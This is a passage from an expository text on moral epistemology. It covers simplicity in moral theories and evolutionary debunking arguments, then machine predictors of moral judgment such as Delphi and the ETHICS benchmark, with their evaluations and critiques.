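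Philosophers also dispute whether a prior should favor simpler theories. Thomas Nagel and Temkin doubt that simplicity is a good standard in moral philosophy. Beckstead mentions their doubts in a footnote but doesn't try to answer them, saying that his arguments don't depend much on simplicity. W. D. Ross, who thought there were several basic duties with no common source, had earlier warned against "a hastily reached simplicity".

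Zhao makes the best case for simplicity here in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, borrowing an argument from the philosophy of science. If two students hand in identical essays, they are far more likely to have worked together than to have written the same words by chance. Similarly, if injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are all wrong, perhaps one feature, such as causing suffering, makes them wrong.

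Suppose there are ten kinds of act. On the pluralist view, each can be wrong or permissible independently of the others, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If a single feature decides all ten, and there are twenty candidate features, there are at most twenty patterns. Provided that exactly one feature fits the pattern we find, the probability of that pattern before we looked at any judgments was 1 in 20 on the single-feature view and 1 in 1,024 on the pluralist view. Finding it therefore favors the single-feature view by about 51 to 1.

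Ross wouldn't accept these numbers. He thought it self-evident that breaking a promise counts against an act, so he would hardly have given that claim a probability of one half. There may also be far more than twenty candidate features. Zhao allows for such disagreement, and says that the choice between a simple theory and a complex one depends partly on which kind we expected beforehand and partly on how much we trust our judgments.

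Very noisy intuitions are a further problem, because the simple theory's advantage of 51 to 1 came from matching the judgments and shrinks as they become less reliable. If each judgment is wrong 40% of the time, and each of the other nineteen features matches five of the ten, the advantage falls to about 1.1 to 1. A little error helps a simple theory, because one miss no longer rules it out, but a lot of error also takes away the evidence for it. Anyone who trusts intuitions as little as Hanson does needs another reason to expect the moral truth to be simple. Zhao thinks moral naturalists tend to have one, since they take moral facts to be part of the natural world and expect nature to have simple explanations. Non-naturalists have less reason to expect a simple moral truth.

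Another commenter on *Minimal Morality* raised a more basic difficulty for anti-realists, objecting that there can be no error unless there is a right answer. Anti-realists can reply that an intuition is in error when it differs from what the person would judge after reflection. Order effects count as errors by this standard, because hardly anyone would, on reflection, want the order of two questions to decide whether killing someone is permissible. But people's reflective judgments may be as complicated as the many things they care about, so anti-realists can correct for noise without expecting a simple theory.

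## Deciding whether evolution discredits some intuitions

Evolution is a possible source of bias that everyone shares. Parents who cared no more for their own children than for other people's would have left fewer descendants, so nearly everyone alive today feels that their own children come first. We can't check this feeling for bias by comparing it with the feelings of people who evolved differently, because we can't find any such people. If natural selection gave us a moral intuition for reasons unrelated to its truth, perhaps the intuition shouldn't count as data.

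This is a debunking argument, which means an argument that a belief lacks support because its cause has no connection with its truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the evolutionary version roughly this form:

1. We believe a moral claim because of an intuition, and evolution explains why we have the intuition.
2. Evolution does not track moral truth.
3. Therefore we are not justified in believing the claim.

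The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the idea with an imaginary pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that your belief came from such a pill, you should stop relying on it until you had looked up the battle, even though Napoleon did lose.

Merely having a cause doesn't discredit a belief, since every belief has one. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease prompted those views, Marx gave reasons for them, and we should judge the reasons. A belief's cause matters more when people have no further reasons to give, as is often true of intuitions.

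Some philosophers apply the argument globally, to all moral intuitions. Others apply it selectively, usually to the intuitions that count against utilitarianism.

### What debunking does to a score

An intuition is evidence for a moral claim only if people are more likely to have it when the claim is true than when it is false. If evolution would have produced the intuition either way, then:

P(intuition | claim true) / P(intuition | claim false) = 1

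Multiplying a theory's odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the intuition has no effect on them. Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion about the common preference for a great pain in the distant future over a smaller one soon. He thought that because evolution explains this preference, the fact that we all share it is no reason to think it justified, though it still might be.

Suppose theory U matches 70 of 100 judgments and theory D matches 90. We then decide that evolution discredits 25 of the judgments:

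| | All 100 judgments | The 25 debunked | The remaining 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory U | 70 | 3 | 67 |
| Theory D | 90 | 23 | 67 |

D led by 20 matches, but the theories are now tied. If D has even one more fitted exception than U, the Akaike criterion favors U.

U gets no credit for the 22 debunked judgments it missed. Debunking a judgment removes a reason to believe it, but doesn't show that it is false. We could count those misses in U's favor only if we thought evolution makes people wrong more often than chance.

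The tie also depends on the 25 judgments having no connection with the truth at all. If they are even slightly reliable, they still favor D. But if evolution is a single source of error behind them all, together they may count for little more than one judgment, as with the twenty counterexamples. Beckstead similarly recommends extra suspicion of judgments that fit a known pattern of bias, even when we feel sure that the bias didn't produce them.

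We should also look at how someone chose the 25 debunked judgments, because they include 22 of U's 30 misses. The evolutionary explanation may show why D was ahead, or a defender of U may have gone looking for ways to explain its failures.

If evolution discredits all 100 judgments, none are left to score the theories against. Relying on priors instead wouldn't help much, because the hunches behind them probably have an evolutionary history too.

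### Street's Darwinian dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) presents a global version of the argument, which targets realism about value in general, not only about morality.

Street begins with judgments people make in nearly every culture, such as that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to help those who have helped us. Creatures who believed the opposite would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also tend to help others who have groomed them or shared food. Street thinks selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that our moral beliefs grew out of those tendencies rather than being inherited in full.

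Realists must then say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth. If there is no relation, it would take an amazing coincidence for our values to be mostly true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

Street argues that if evolution distorted all our values at the start, we cannot rely on reflection to correct them, because when we reflect, we assess some of our values in the light of others that are also distorted. This is her answer to a realist who might reply that people have spent thousands of years correcting their values by reflection.

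The realist's other option is to say that evolution did track moral truth, because ancestors who could recognize what they had reason to do survived more often. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On her account, valuing one's children led people to protect them, and protecting them led to more descendants. This explanation doesn't need to assume that children really are valuable. By contrast, we can't explain why good eyesight helped our ancestors avoid snakes without assuming that there were snakes.

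Joyce's argument is similar but applies only to moral judgments, and he concludes that none of them is justified. He suggests that we might keep talking about right and wrong as a useful fiction. Street finds such widespread scepticism implausible and concludes that we should give up realism. On Joyce's view, a score would therefore be no evidence about what is right, but Street could still use one as evidence about what we would value after reflection.

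### Singer and Greene on the footbridge

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, wants to discard some intuitions and keep others. Most people would flip the trolley switch but think it wrong to push the man off the footbridge. Singer suggests that for most of human history people could only hurt each other at close quarters, so we evolved a strong emotional reaction against doing so. Killing someone by throwing a railway switch has only been possible for a century or two, so the thought of it produces no such reaction. He thinks it is morally irrelevant how long a method of killing has existed, so he would give the footbridge intuition no weight. Cutting up a healthy patient is also close-quarters violence, so he would presumably have to discard the transplant intuition too.

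Singer keeps the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. He calls this a rational intuition and doubts that evolution explains it, since our ancestors gained nothing from caring about strangers just because they were human.

His evidence came largely from the psychologist Joshua Greene, whose experiments Berker (2009) reviews in detail in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. Greene's dual-process theory says that emotional processes drive typically deontological judgments, while processes more like abstract reasoning drive typically utilitarian ones. In a 2001 study, two groups of nine people judged dozens of dilemmas in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were "personal", meaning roughly that the action would seriously injure a particular person and would not just redirect an existing threat. These produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, while impersonal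 dilemmas produced more in areas associated with abstract reasoning. A 2004 study added 32 people and found much the same.

Greene also predicted that people would take longer to approve of a personal harm, because they would have to overcome their emotional reaction. Approving answers took 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 for disapproving ones. Singer considered this a sign that some people had reasoned their way past their feelings. But the personal dilemmas included one about an architect who could push a hated boss off a building and get away with it. Nearly everyone quickly rejected cases like this, which lowered the average time for disapproving answers. When Greene's team excluded such cases, they found no reliable difference. Greene (2009) accepted that critics had overturned his interpretation of these response times, but argued that other studies still supported the theory.

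Those studies had mixed results. In one, people judged difficult personal dilemmas while doing another demanding task. The task slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the task would make utilitarian answers less common, but it didn't. Patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion gave more utilitarian answers than other people did, but they also had damage to an area involved in deliberate reasoning. Greene's own scans linked activity in one area involved in emotion to *utilitarian* answers.

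Greene's way of sorting the dilemmas was a bigger problem. When five moral philosophers reviewed the 41 moral dilemmas, a majority found a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 15. Kamm had also described a case in which five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Pushing the turntable moves them to safety but rams it into a bystander, who dies. Kamm thinks this is permissible, though it counts as personal by Greene's definition. Greene has since admitted that the definition doesn't work.

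*Pushing moral buttons* (2009), by Greene and colleagues, tested a narrower idea based on "personal force", which a person uses when their own muscles generate the force that hits the victim. According to *The Psychologist*, students judged the agent especially harshly for using personal force and intending the harm. They were less harsh if the agent accidentally knocked the man off the bridge while trying to reach a switch, or killed him by using a switch.

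Participants in the same study who wouldn't accept that killing one person was certain to save the five also tended to judge the killing wrong. Another possible explanation, according to Berker, is that some of them objected to killing a man for only a chance of saving others.

The effect of personal force has nevertheless replicated well. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports a study in 45 countries that found it in every cultural cluster. Intention made the effect stronger in the United States and other Western countries, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive. These results are good evidence that personal force influences people's verdicts, but much weaker evidence that evolution is the reason, since children everywhere probably also learn not to push people.

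### Which factors matter morally?

Even if evolution made us sensitive to personal force, we can ignore the footbridge verdict only if personal force is morally irrelevant, which no brain scan can show. Berker argues that Singer and Greene's argument depends entirely on this moral judgment and would be just as strong if the reaction to pushing were unemotional or had no evolutionary history.

Deontologists can similarly argue that utilitarian judgments leave out something morally relevant by treating people as containers of well-being. We would then have to decide which of these moral judgments to trust, which was the original dispute between the two theories.

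Singer and Greene both accept that they need a moral premise. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that science can still help by showing which features our judgments respond to. Few people would guess that personal force affects their judgments, and few would defend it as a moral principle once they knew.

That seems a good reply, but it depends on how we describe the feature. Berker points out that Greene's earlier definition separated starting a new threat from redirecting an existing one. Whether the killer created the threat sounds morally relevant, even if whether someone was killed "up close" may not.

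Greene also argues that we should rely more on deliberate reasoning for problems that evolution, culture and experience haven't prepared us for. He compares our automatic reactions to a camera's point-and-shoot setting, which works well in familiar conditions. This argument doesn't require calling any particular feature irrelevant. It is more convincing for a problem like climate change than for pushing someone off a bridge, because people have had plenty of experience with violence at close quarters, though seldom with violence that saves five lives.

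Anyone who removes judgments from a score on these grounds should allow for being wrong about what matters. Suppose we are 70% sure that personal force is irrelevant. If it is irrelevant, the footbridge verdict has a 50% chance of being right, and if it is relevant, the chance is 90%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62%. The verdict therefore favors a theory that matches it by about 1.6 to 1, instead of the 9 to 1 it would if we were sure personal force was relevant, so it should still count, but much less.

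### Do utilitarian intuitions survive?

Kahane argues that selective debunkers can't easily limit their argument to the intuitions they want to discredit. Greene had asked how we could defend ignoring distant children in desperate need if only an accident of evolution makes us insensitive to them. But evolution also explains why we care about other people at all, so an egoist could ask why we should make sacrifices for anyone.

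Singer answers that evolution can explain concern for relatives and for people who return favors, but not impartial concern for everyone. In 2012 he and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek used this argument to defend a principle from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. They argued that believing this would not have helped people leave descendants, so the best explanation of why careful thinkers accept it is that they recognize its truth by reason. In a later book, they also defend utilitarianism by arguing that the usual objections rest on unreliable intuitions about cases, as Galan Tames (2018) points out in *Intuitions about Cases and Principles*. Galan Tames thinks that intuitions about cases should carry as much weight as intuitions about principles, other things being equal.

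Kahane thinks the evolutionary argument threatens impartial concern too. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. We might tell him that his own grass isn't special, and that if he should count any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for our families, we can't justify concern for everyone by extending it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that they don't start from concern for family, because they find the impartial principle self-evident.

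Their reply leaves open what is good for people, and utilitarians can't judge any case without an answer to that. Kahane considers the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad among the easiest to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have been unlikely to survive. Utilitarians may say that we know pain is bad just from feeling it. Street rejects the realist version of this claim and argues that the badness of pain depends on our attitudes.

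U's tie with D therefore may not hold. If we also remove every judgment that depends on pain being bad or on other people's welfare mattering, U will lose many of its 67 remaining matches. Kahane suspects that a thorough purge would leave something far stranger than utilitarianism, "more Nietzsche than Singer".

### Realist replies to the global argument

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova argues that we can't assess how reliable our moral beliefs are without making some moral assumptions. If we set aside every moral belief, we have no idea what the moral truth is like, so we can't say that evolution has probably led us away from it. If we keep a few beliefs, such as that pain is bad and survival is usually good, then much of what evolution led us to believe looks about right.

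Debunkers can reply that we sometimes ought to give up a belief even when we have no evidence that it is false. If you learn that your beliefs about a distant country came from a pill that produces beliefs at random, you should stop trusting them, even though you can't show that any of them is mistaken. Vavova's objection also does little to protect the footbridge verdict, because Singer openly relies on moral assumptions when he dismisses that verdict.

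David Enoch accepts that evolution didn't select moral beliefs for their truth, but explains how many of them could be true anyway, through a third factor connected to both the beliefs and the truths. Selection favored creatures that valued survival and the things that promote it. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of their beliefs about value would be true, even though neither the beliefs nor the truths affect the other. On this account, the likelihood ratio for some evolved intuitions is above 1, so they stay in the score.

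The obvious objection is that evolution would have made us believe survival is good whether or not it is. Enoch can answer that nobody can defend a basic source of belief without relying on it at some point. We check our eyesight by looking at things. But looking can also show us that our eyes were wrong, whereas nearly any species could use its own values to conclude that evolution had given it the right ones. Darwin imagined that if people had evolved to be more like bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Philosophers in such a society could repeat Enoch's argument but assume that the good of the hive matters most.

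In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can answer Street whether a particular normative claim is true or false. He concludes that evolution adds nothing to their existing worries about moral knowledge. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the option Street thought unscientific, that evolution tracked moral truth, and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

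Realists can also question whether evolution explains our moral beliefs well enough to discredit them. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people sometimes recognize moral facts, a purely evolutionary explanation of their moral beliefs is incomplete, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs. Debunkers therefore can't assume that people never recognize moral facts, though this argument doesn't show that people do. Kahane adds that moral beliefs vary too much between and within cultures for evolution to explain all of them directly. If evolution influenced some beliefs more than others, we should lower our confidence more in those it influenced more.

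In *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, Hopster (2018) thinks the details of human evolution matter more than many philosophers have assumed. He argues that debunkers can strengthen their case by combining Street's evolutionary claims with those of the philosopher Michael Ruse, and that realists who reject the evolutionary premise still face an empirical challenge.

A recent exchange concerns what natural selection can explain. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, every child in a classroom can read at a certain level because the school admitted only children who could. The admission rule explains why the room is full of good readers, but not how any particular child learned to read. In 2017 Louise Hanson argued that if natural selection explains our moral beliefs, it doesn't do so in a way that bears on whether they are justified. In a senior thesis, *Quantification,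 Predication, and Epistemic Defeat*, Arjomand (2026) replies that selection is one of the causes of each individual having the moral beliefs they have and not others, and concludes that we should be pessimistic about moral knowledge. But being one of the causes is not enough on Kahane's account, where a distorting cause discredits a belief only if it leaves no room for anything that tracks the truth.

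### Why anti-realists are less exposed

These arguments work only if there is a moral truth that evolution could have led us to miss. Street avoids the problem by holding that what a person has reason to do depends on what they would value in reflective equilibrium. On this view, evolution influenced what we have reason to do by influencing the values we start from, so a match between our values and our reasons would not be a coincidence.

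Kahane points out that an anti-realist like Bernard Williams had no reason to be impressed by Greene and Singer's case against deontology. In the example with U and D, the two theories tie at 67 for a realist who accepts the selective argument. An anti-realist who still endorses the 25 disputed judgments after reflection can keep them, so D stays ahead by 90 to 70. Kahane finds it odd that someone might have to move from Kantian ethics to utilitarianism just because they had become a realist.

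Anti-realists can't ignore the evidence entirely, though, because learning where a judgment came from may change what they think on reflection. Someone who learns that they object to the footbridge killing mostly because it involves pushing may decide that this is a silly reason, and by their own standard the judgment should then stop counting. Someone else may learn the same thing and still think it wrong to push the man.

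## Training a machine to predict moral judgments

A trained predictor is a machine-learning model that researchers fit to many human moral judgments so that it can predict further ones. The theories in the earlier sections all started from principles that somebody had chosen, whereas a trained predictor learns patterns from the judgments and stores them in millions or billions of numerical weights. The Moral Machine network was small and could handle only dilemmas about self-driving cars, but later predictors accept almost any situation that can be described in a sentence.

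### Building Delphi

The best-known system trained to predict moral judgments is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that the public sent it more than four million queries. A user types in a situation, and Delphi classifies it as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a short comment such as "it's rude".

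The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), presents Delphi as a way of carrying out Rawls's 1951 procedure on a large scale, although the people judging did not have to meet his conditions for a competent judge. Their judgments make up the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines four existing datasets:

| Source | Items | Content |
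|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | short narratives with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | online posts, labeled for offensive implications |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | short scenarios in which someone does or doesn't act wrongly |

The total of about 1.7 million items came from far fewer separate judgments, because the researchers used templates to turn one judgment into several items. For example, they took the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, swapped "kind" for "rude", and taught Delphi to accept the original and reject the altered version. They also rewrote statements as questions and added background to simple actions.

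Jiang and colleagues describe the annotators as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) note in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that, for some of the datasets, we know only that the annotators worked through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Its American workers tend to be younger, poorer, better educated and more Democratic than the US population. Collecting 1.7 million items does not correct a bias that these workers share.

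Only part of Delphi's training came from the Norm Bank. The researchers started with T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text. A team that included some of Delphi's developers had trained it further on questions about everyday common sense, producing a model called UNICORN. Moral judgments often depend on common sense. For example, understanding why nobody should ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires some knowledge of electricity. Training UNICORN on the Norm Bank to produce Delphi took about three more days.

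### How well it predicts

Delphi scored 92.8% on held-out judgments. That figure seems to come from a fairly lenient test. For each of 1,000 held-out items, three crowdworkers judged whether Delphi's written answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Someone who would have said "it's okay" might still find "it's rude" plausible.

Delphi also reached high accuracy with surprisingly little of its training data. Its accuracy was 86.9% with 0.1% of the data (fewer than two thousand items) and 93.2% with all of it, so a thousand times as much data removed only about half of the errors. T5 and UNICORN had presumably already learned most of what the task required from text that people wrote for other purposes.

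Jiang and colleagues concluded instead that developers have to teach language models morality explicitly. They noted that GPT-3 scored only 60.2% on the Norm Bank and that GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5%. But neither model had seen examples of the task. When the researchers put some examples in GPT-3's prompt, its score rose to 82.8%, higher than the much more capable GPT-4's score without examples. Much of Delphi's lead therefore probably came from having learned the Norm Bank's wording and labeling conventions.

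A more recent experiment, reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), supports this reading. It used four open models from 2024 that had been trained to continue text but not to act as chatbots. Each model was given 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank without the human labels. A search procedure started with a few random labels and kept changing them to find a set in which the model could predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradicted each other. For every model, the final labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time, which was about as good as training the models on human labels.

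The procedure resembles reflective equilibrium, since it adjusts judgments until they cohere, but the model used to assess coherence was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its output is hardly independent evidence that the crowd was right. The 81% also isn't directly comparable to Delphi's 92.8%, because the items and scoring were different. These models are small and old by late 2026 standards, and current leading models could probably do better.

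### Adding context

A predictor could score well on everyday items by learning to treat words like "killing" as bad and words like "helping" as good. To rule this out, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add context to simple actions. Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It was 16.1% more accurate than GPT-3 on these situations.

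Whenever added context made people's judgments more or less favorable, Delphi's judgments moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases they moved by a similar amount. This is decent evidence that Delphi does more than react to single words, although the researchers wrote the situations and the Norm Bank contains many actions with added context. Training on a mixture of simple and more complex items worked better than training on simple ones alone (89.7% against 87.1%), even though the mixed set was a seventh of the size.

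Fraser and colleagues adapted questionnaires that psychologists use on people to test which general principles Delphi's answers follow. One of these, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, covers two separate ideas that a utilitarian would accept. Delphi's answers agreed with every item about treating everyone's well-being as equally important, but with none about harming some people for the greater good. On another questionnaire, its answers gave most weight to care and fairness, a pattern psychologists find typical of American liberals. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers tend to reflect the views of the people who labeled its data.

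### Errors that the crowd didn't make

Most of these tests compare Delphi with the kind of people who produced its training data, but the human-rights test compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements from the Declaration, such as that people have the right to own property, with 213 kinds of people, such as women, poor people and Iranians. They assumed that everybody has all of these rights, so they counted it as an error whenever Delphi disagreed.

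Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 statements. The error rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, with the strongest bias against poor, homeless and lower-class people, but zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been answers to a factual question, though this less easily excuses the errors that remained with "should". For example, "People from North Korea have the right to a fair trial" is false as a description of what North Korean law delivers.

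The models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested did worse, with average error rates of 12.0% before chatbot training and 9.9% after it. The search for coherent labels lowered the error rate to 4.1%. The older specialized predictor still had the lowest error rate here, perhaps because it had learned from Social Bias Frames to reject prejudiced statements.

Delphi also made mistakes about manners, such as calling it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people consider this unclean. It even mishandled queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Almost no annotator would have hesitated over this, so shared bias doesn't explain the error. Jiang and colleagues say that the Norm Bank contains too few such trade-offs. Crowdworkers asked about everyday life seldom mention genocide, and a good purpose like creating jobs usually does make an act more acceptable. The 92.8%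 is an average over items that resemble the training data, and someone typing strange questions into a website will soon ask one that doesn't.

### Two hybrid versions

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting these errors. They took their inspiration from reflective equilibrium.

For the first, Delphi+, the researchers selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into the website, many of them about race, gender or other social identities. They showed annotators each query with Delphi's answer and asked them to correct the answer if it was wrong, then trained the model on the resulting judgments as well as the Norm Bank. This cut errors on the human-rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. Delphi+ still learned only from crowd judgments, but the researchers supplied the top-down part by choosing which subjects needed more of them.

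The second version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it works as follows:

1. It splits the query into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and has GPT-3 produce paraphrases of the whole.
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each part and paraphrase.
3. Another program infers likely causes and effects of the act. From these, the system derives further verdicts using ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".
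4. It marks which verdicts contradict each other, then searches for the set that keeps as many verdicts as possible while avoiding contradictions.
5. The majority of the verdicts in that set decides the answer, which here is negative.

Delphi's verdicts on the whole query and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other verdicts have a weight of 1. The researchers chose these weights because they worked well on development cases, so they are free parameters like those in the Moral Machine models. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries collected from the website and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

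People can check which verdicts produced an answer, which is an advantage over a neural network alone. However, the system falls well short of reflective equilibrium, because Gert's rules never change in response to a case and Delphi's verdicts stay the same even after they are overridden. Jiang and colleagues call these versions first steps and stress that they aren't endorsing Gert's theory.

### The ETHICS benchmark

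Researchers compare predictors with one another on shared tests. The most prominent one in this area is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, four of which take their names from theories or concepts in moral philosophy. The last two columns give the scores of ALBERT-xxlarge, the model with the best average in the original paper:

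| Part | What the model must decide | Standard test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | 59.9% | 38.2% |
| Deontology | whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable, or whether a duty belongs to a role | 64.1% | 37.2% |
| Virtue ethics | whether a character trait fits what someone did | 64.1% | 37.8% |
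| Utilitarianism | which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| Commonsense morality | whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 85.1% | 59.0% |

The hard test consists of examples that two smaller models had found especially difficult.

In the justice, deontology and virtue parts, the examples come in groups, and a model scores only if it gets every example in a group right. This makes models look less accurate than they are on individual examples. A model that is right about each example 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four examples in a group right only 66% of the time. Random guessing would get all four right 6.3% of the time.

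#### Filtering for agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear cases rather than dilemmas. Crowdworkers wrote most of the examples, and other workers relabeled them. For justice, deontology and short commonsense scenarios, the researchers kept an example if at least four out of five workers agreed. For virtue ethics, all three workers had to agree about a trait, and for utilitarianism, a majority of seven workers had to agree on the ranking. The longer commonsense scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

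Requiring four out of five workers to agree is not a very strict standard. Suppose 62% of workers would give one label and 38% the other, roughly the split on the trolley switch. If they answer independently, at least four of the five will agree about 44% of the time, and in about one in six of those cases they will agree on the minority's answer. The people who wrote the examples were told to avoid divisive topics, so there are probably few such cases. The Reddit threshold is higher, but it is based on upvotes for comments that voters can read before voting, so the votes aren't independent.

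Even when filtering works, a theory or model can do very well on ETHICS and still be useless on the questions that divide moral theories, because the researchers tried to remove those questions. They separately collected about a thousand contested Reddit posts to test whether models were less confident about them than about clear cases. Given one contested post and one clear one, the best model was less confident about the contested one only 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

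Agreement across countries was fairly high. Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers in India to label the short commonsense examples in the test set, and the workers' majority verdicts matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from misunderstood idioms.

#### Newer scores

Recent models do much better, though differences in scoring make exact comparisons difficult. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports tests of several open models in six languages. In English, one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.87 on two parts of ETHICS. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.) In Hindi, it scored 0.93 on one part and 0.13 on the other. Guessing would score far higher than 0.13 on a yes-or-no question, so the low score more likely reflects a problem with the translated answers than a different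 morality.

*JETHICS* (2025) presents a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark that keeps the strict group scoring. GPT-4o scored over 90% on commonsense morality and utilitarianism but only 44.5% on virtue ethics. The virtue ethics items are in groups of five, so if GPT-4o's errors were independent, 44.5% would correspond to getting about 85% of individual items right.

In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, the coherent labels of Mistral-7B, one of the four models, matched 96% of the commonsense labels. All four models did worst on utilitarianism, where the larger Llama model matched 82% of the labels and the smaller one 60%. Each utilitarianism item involves judging only which situation is more pleasant for one person, so none of them tests the weighing of consequences for many people, which Alizadeh and colleagues suggest is intrinsically difficult.

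### Why the theory-named parts don't test the theories

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that the benchmark is based on a misunderstanding of what separates moral theories. Any plausible theory covers rules, character and consequences, and theories differ in which of these they treat as fundamental. A deontologist and a rule utilitarian can both tell a teacher not to let students cheat, but the rule utilitarian accepts the rule because following it has the best results. The deontology part tests only whether a model recognizes the duty, regardless of why the duty holds. Likewise, a utilitarian can agree that returning extra change is honest without thinking that virtue is the foundation of ethics.

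Another problem with the utilitarianism part is that it measures well-being by pleasantness alone. Among utilitarians, only hedonists hold that well-being consists entirely of pleasure and the absence of pain.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, also relabeled 100 random examples from each of the three parts named after theories. They disagreed with the benchmark's label on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs and thought 17% needed more context. In the deontology part, they thought 8% needed more context and 18% didn't test ethics at all, because anyone who knew what was physically possible could answer them.

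With samples of 100, the true rate of disagreement on utilitarianism could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 27%. It is also unclear that the philosophers were right. One pair of scenarios involves playing hide and seek with a younger brother, who either giggles and smiles or gets tired enough to nap without whining. A philosophy degree doesn't make someone an authority on which scenario is more pleasant, and a majority of seven crowdworkers may be a better guide to typical tastes. Even so, the disagreement shows that a high score on utilitarianism means little. If the two philosophers had taken the test, they would have scored about 81%, roughly the same as ALBERT in 2020.

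*MoReBench*, which uses expert criteria to grade how well models reason within a theory they have been told to use, gives quite different results. Models did best on Kant's deontology (65.9% on average) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8%), ahead of Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%). Utilitarianism therefore comes near the top of this test and at the bottom of the other. The two tests used different models, but they also measure different skills, since ranking experiences by how pleasant they are is not the same as reasoning within Bentham's theory.

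In the original ETHICS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model called RoBERTa-large on the utilitarianism part of the dataset to score how pleasant each situation was. They then described a trolley heading for three people, with a lever that would make it hit one person instead. The model gave pulling the lever −4.6 and not pulling it −7.9, which they describe as in keeping with utilitarianism. But it also rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and everyone on Earth dying above a severe car accident. It had learned roughly what people enjoy reading about happening to a narrator, and its agreement with utilitarians about the trolley may well be luck.

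### Did Delphi's training transfer?

Jiang and colleagues used ETHICS to test whether Delphi's moral training carried over to specific moral frameworks. They trained Delphi on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS and did the same with T5 and UNICORN, the models Delphi was built from. Delphi's accuracy was between 2.5% and 100.9% higher than theirs, in relative terms.

Delphi was trained on part of ETHICS, because the benchmark is one of the Norm Bank's sources. Jiang and colleagues state that only the short commonsense scenarios went into the Norm Bank, so the long commonsense scenarios and the other four parts were new to Delphi. The Norm Bank's count of 21,000 ETHICS items could suggest that the long scenarios were included too, since the benchmark has about 10,000 short and 11,000 long ones. But the templates turned many scenarios into questions as well as statements, so the short scenarios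 alone could also produce about that many items.

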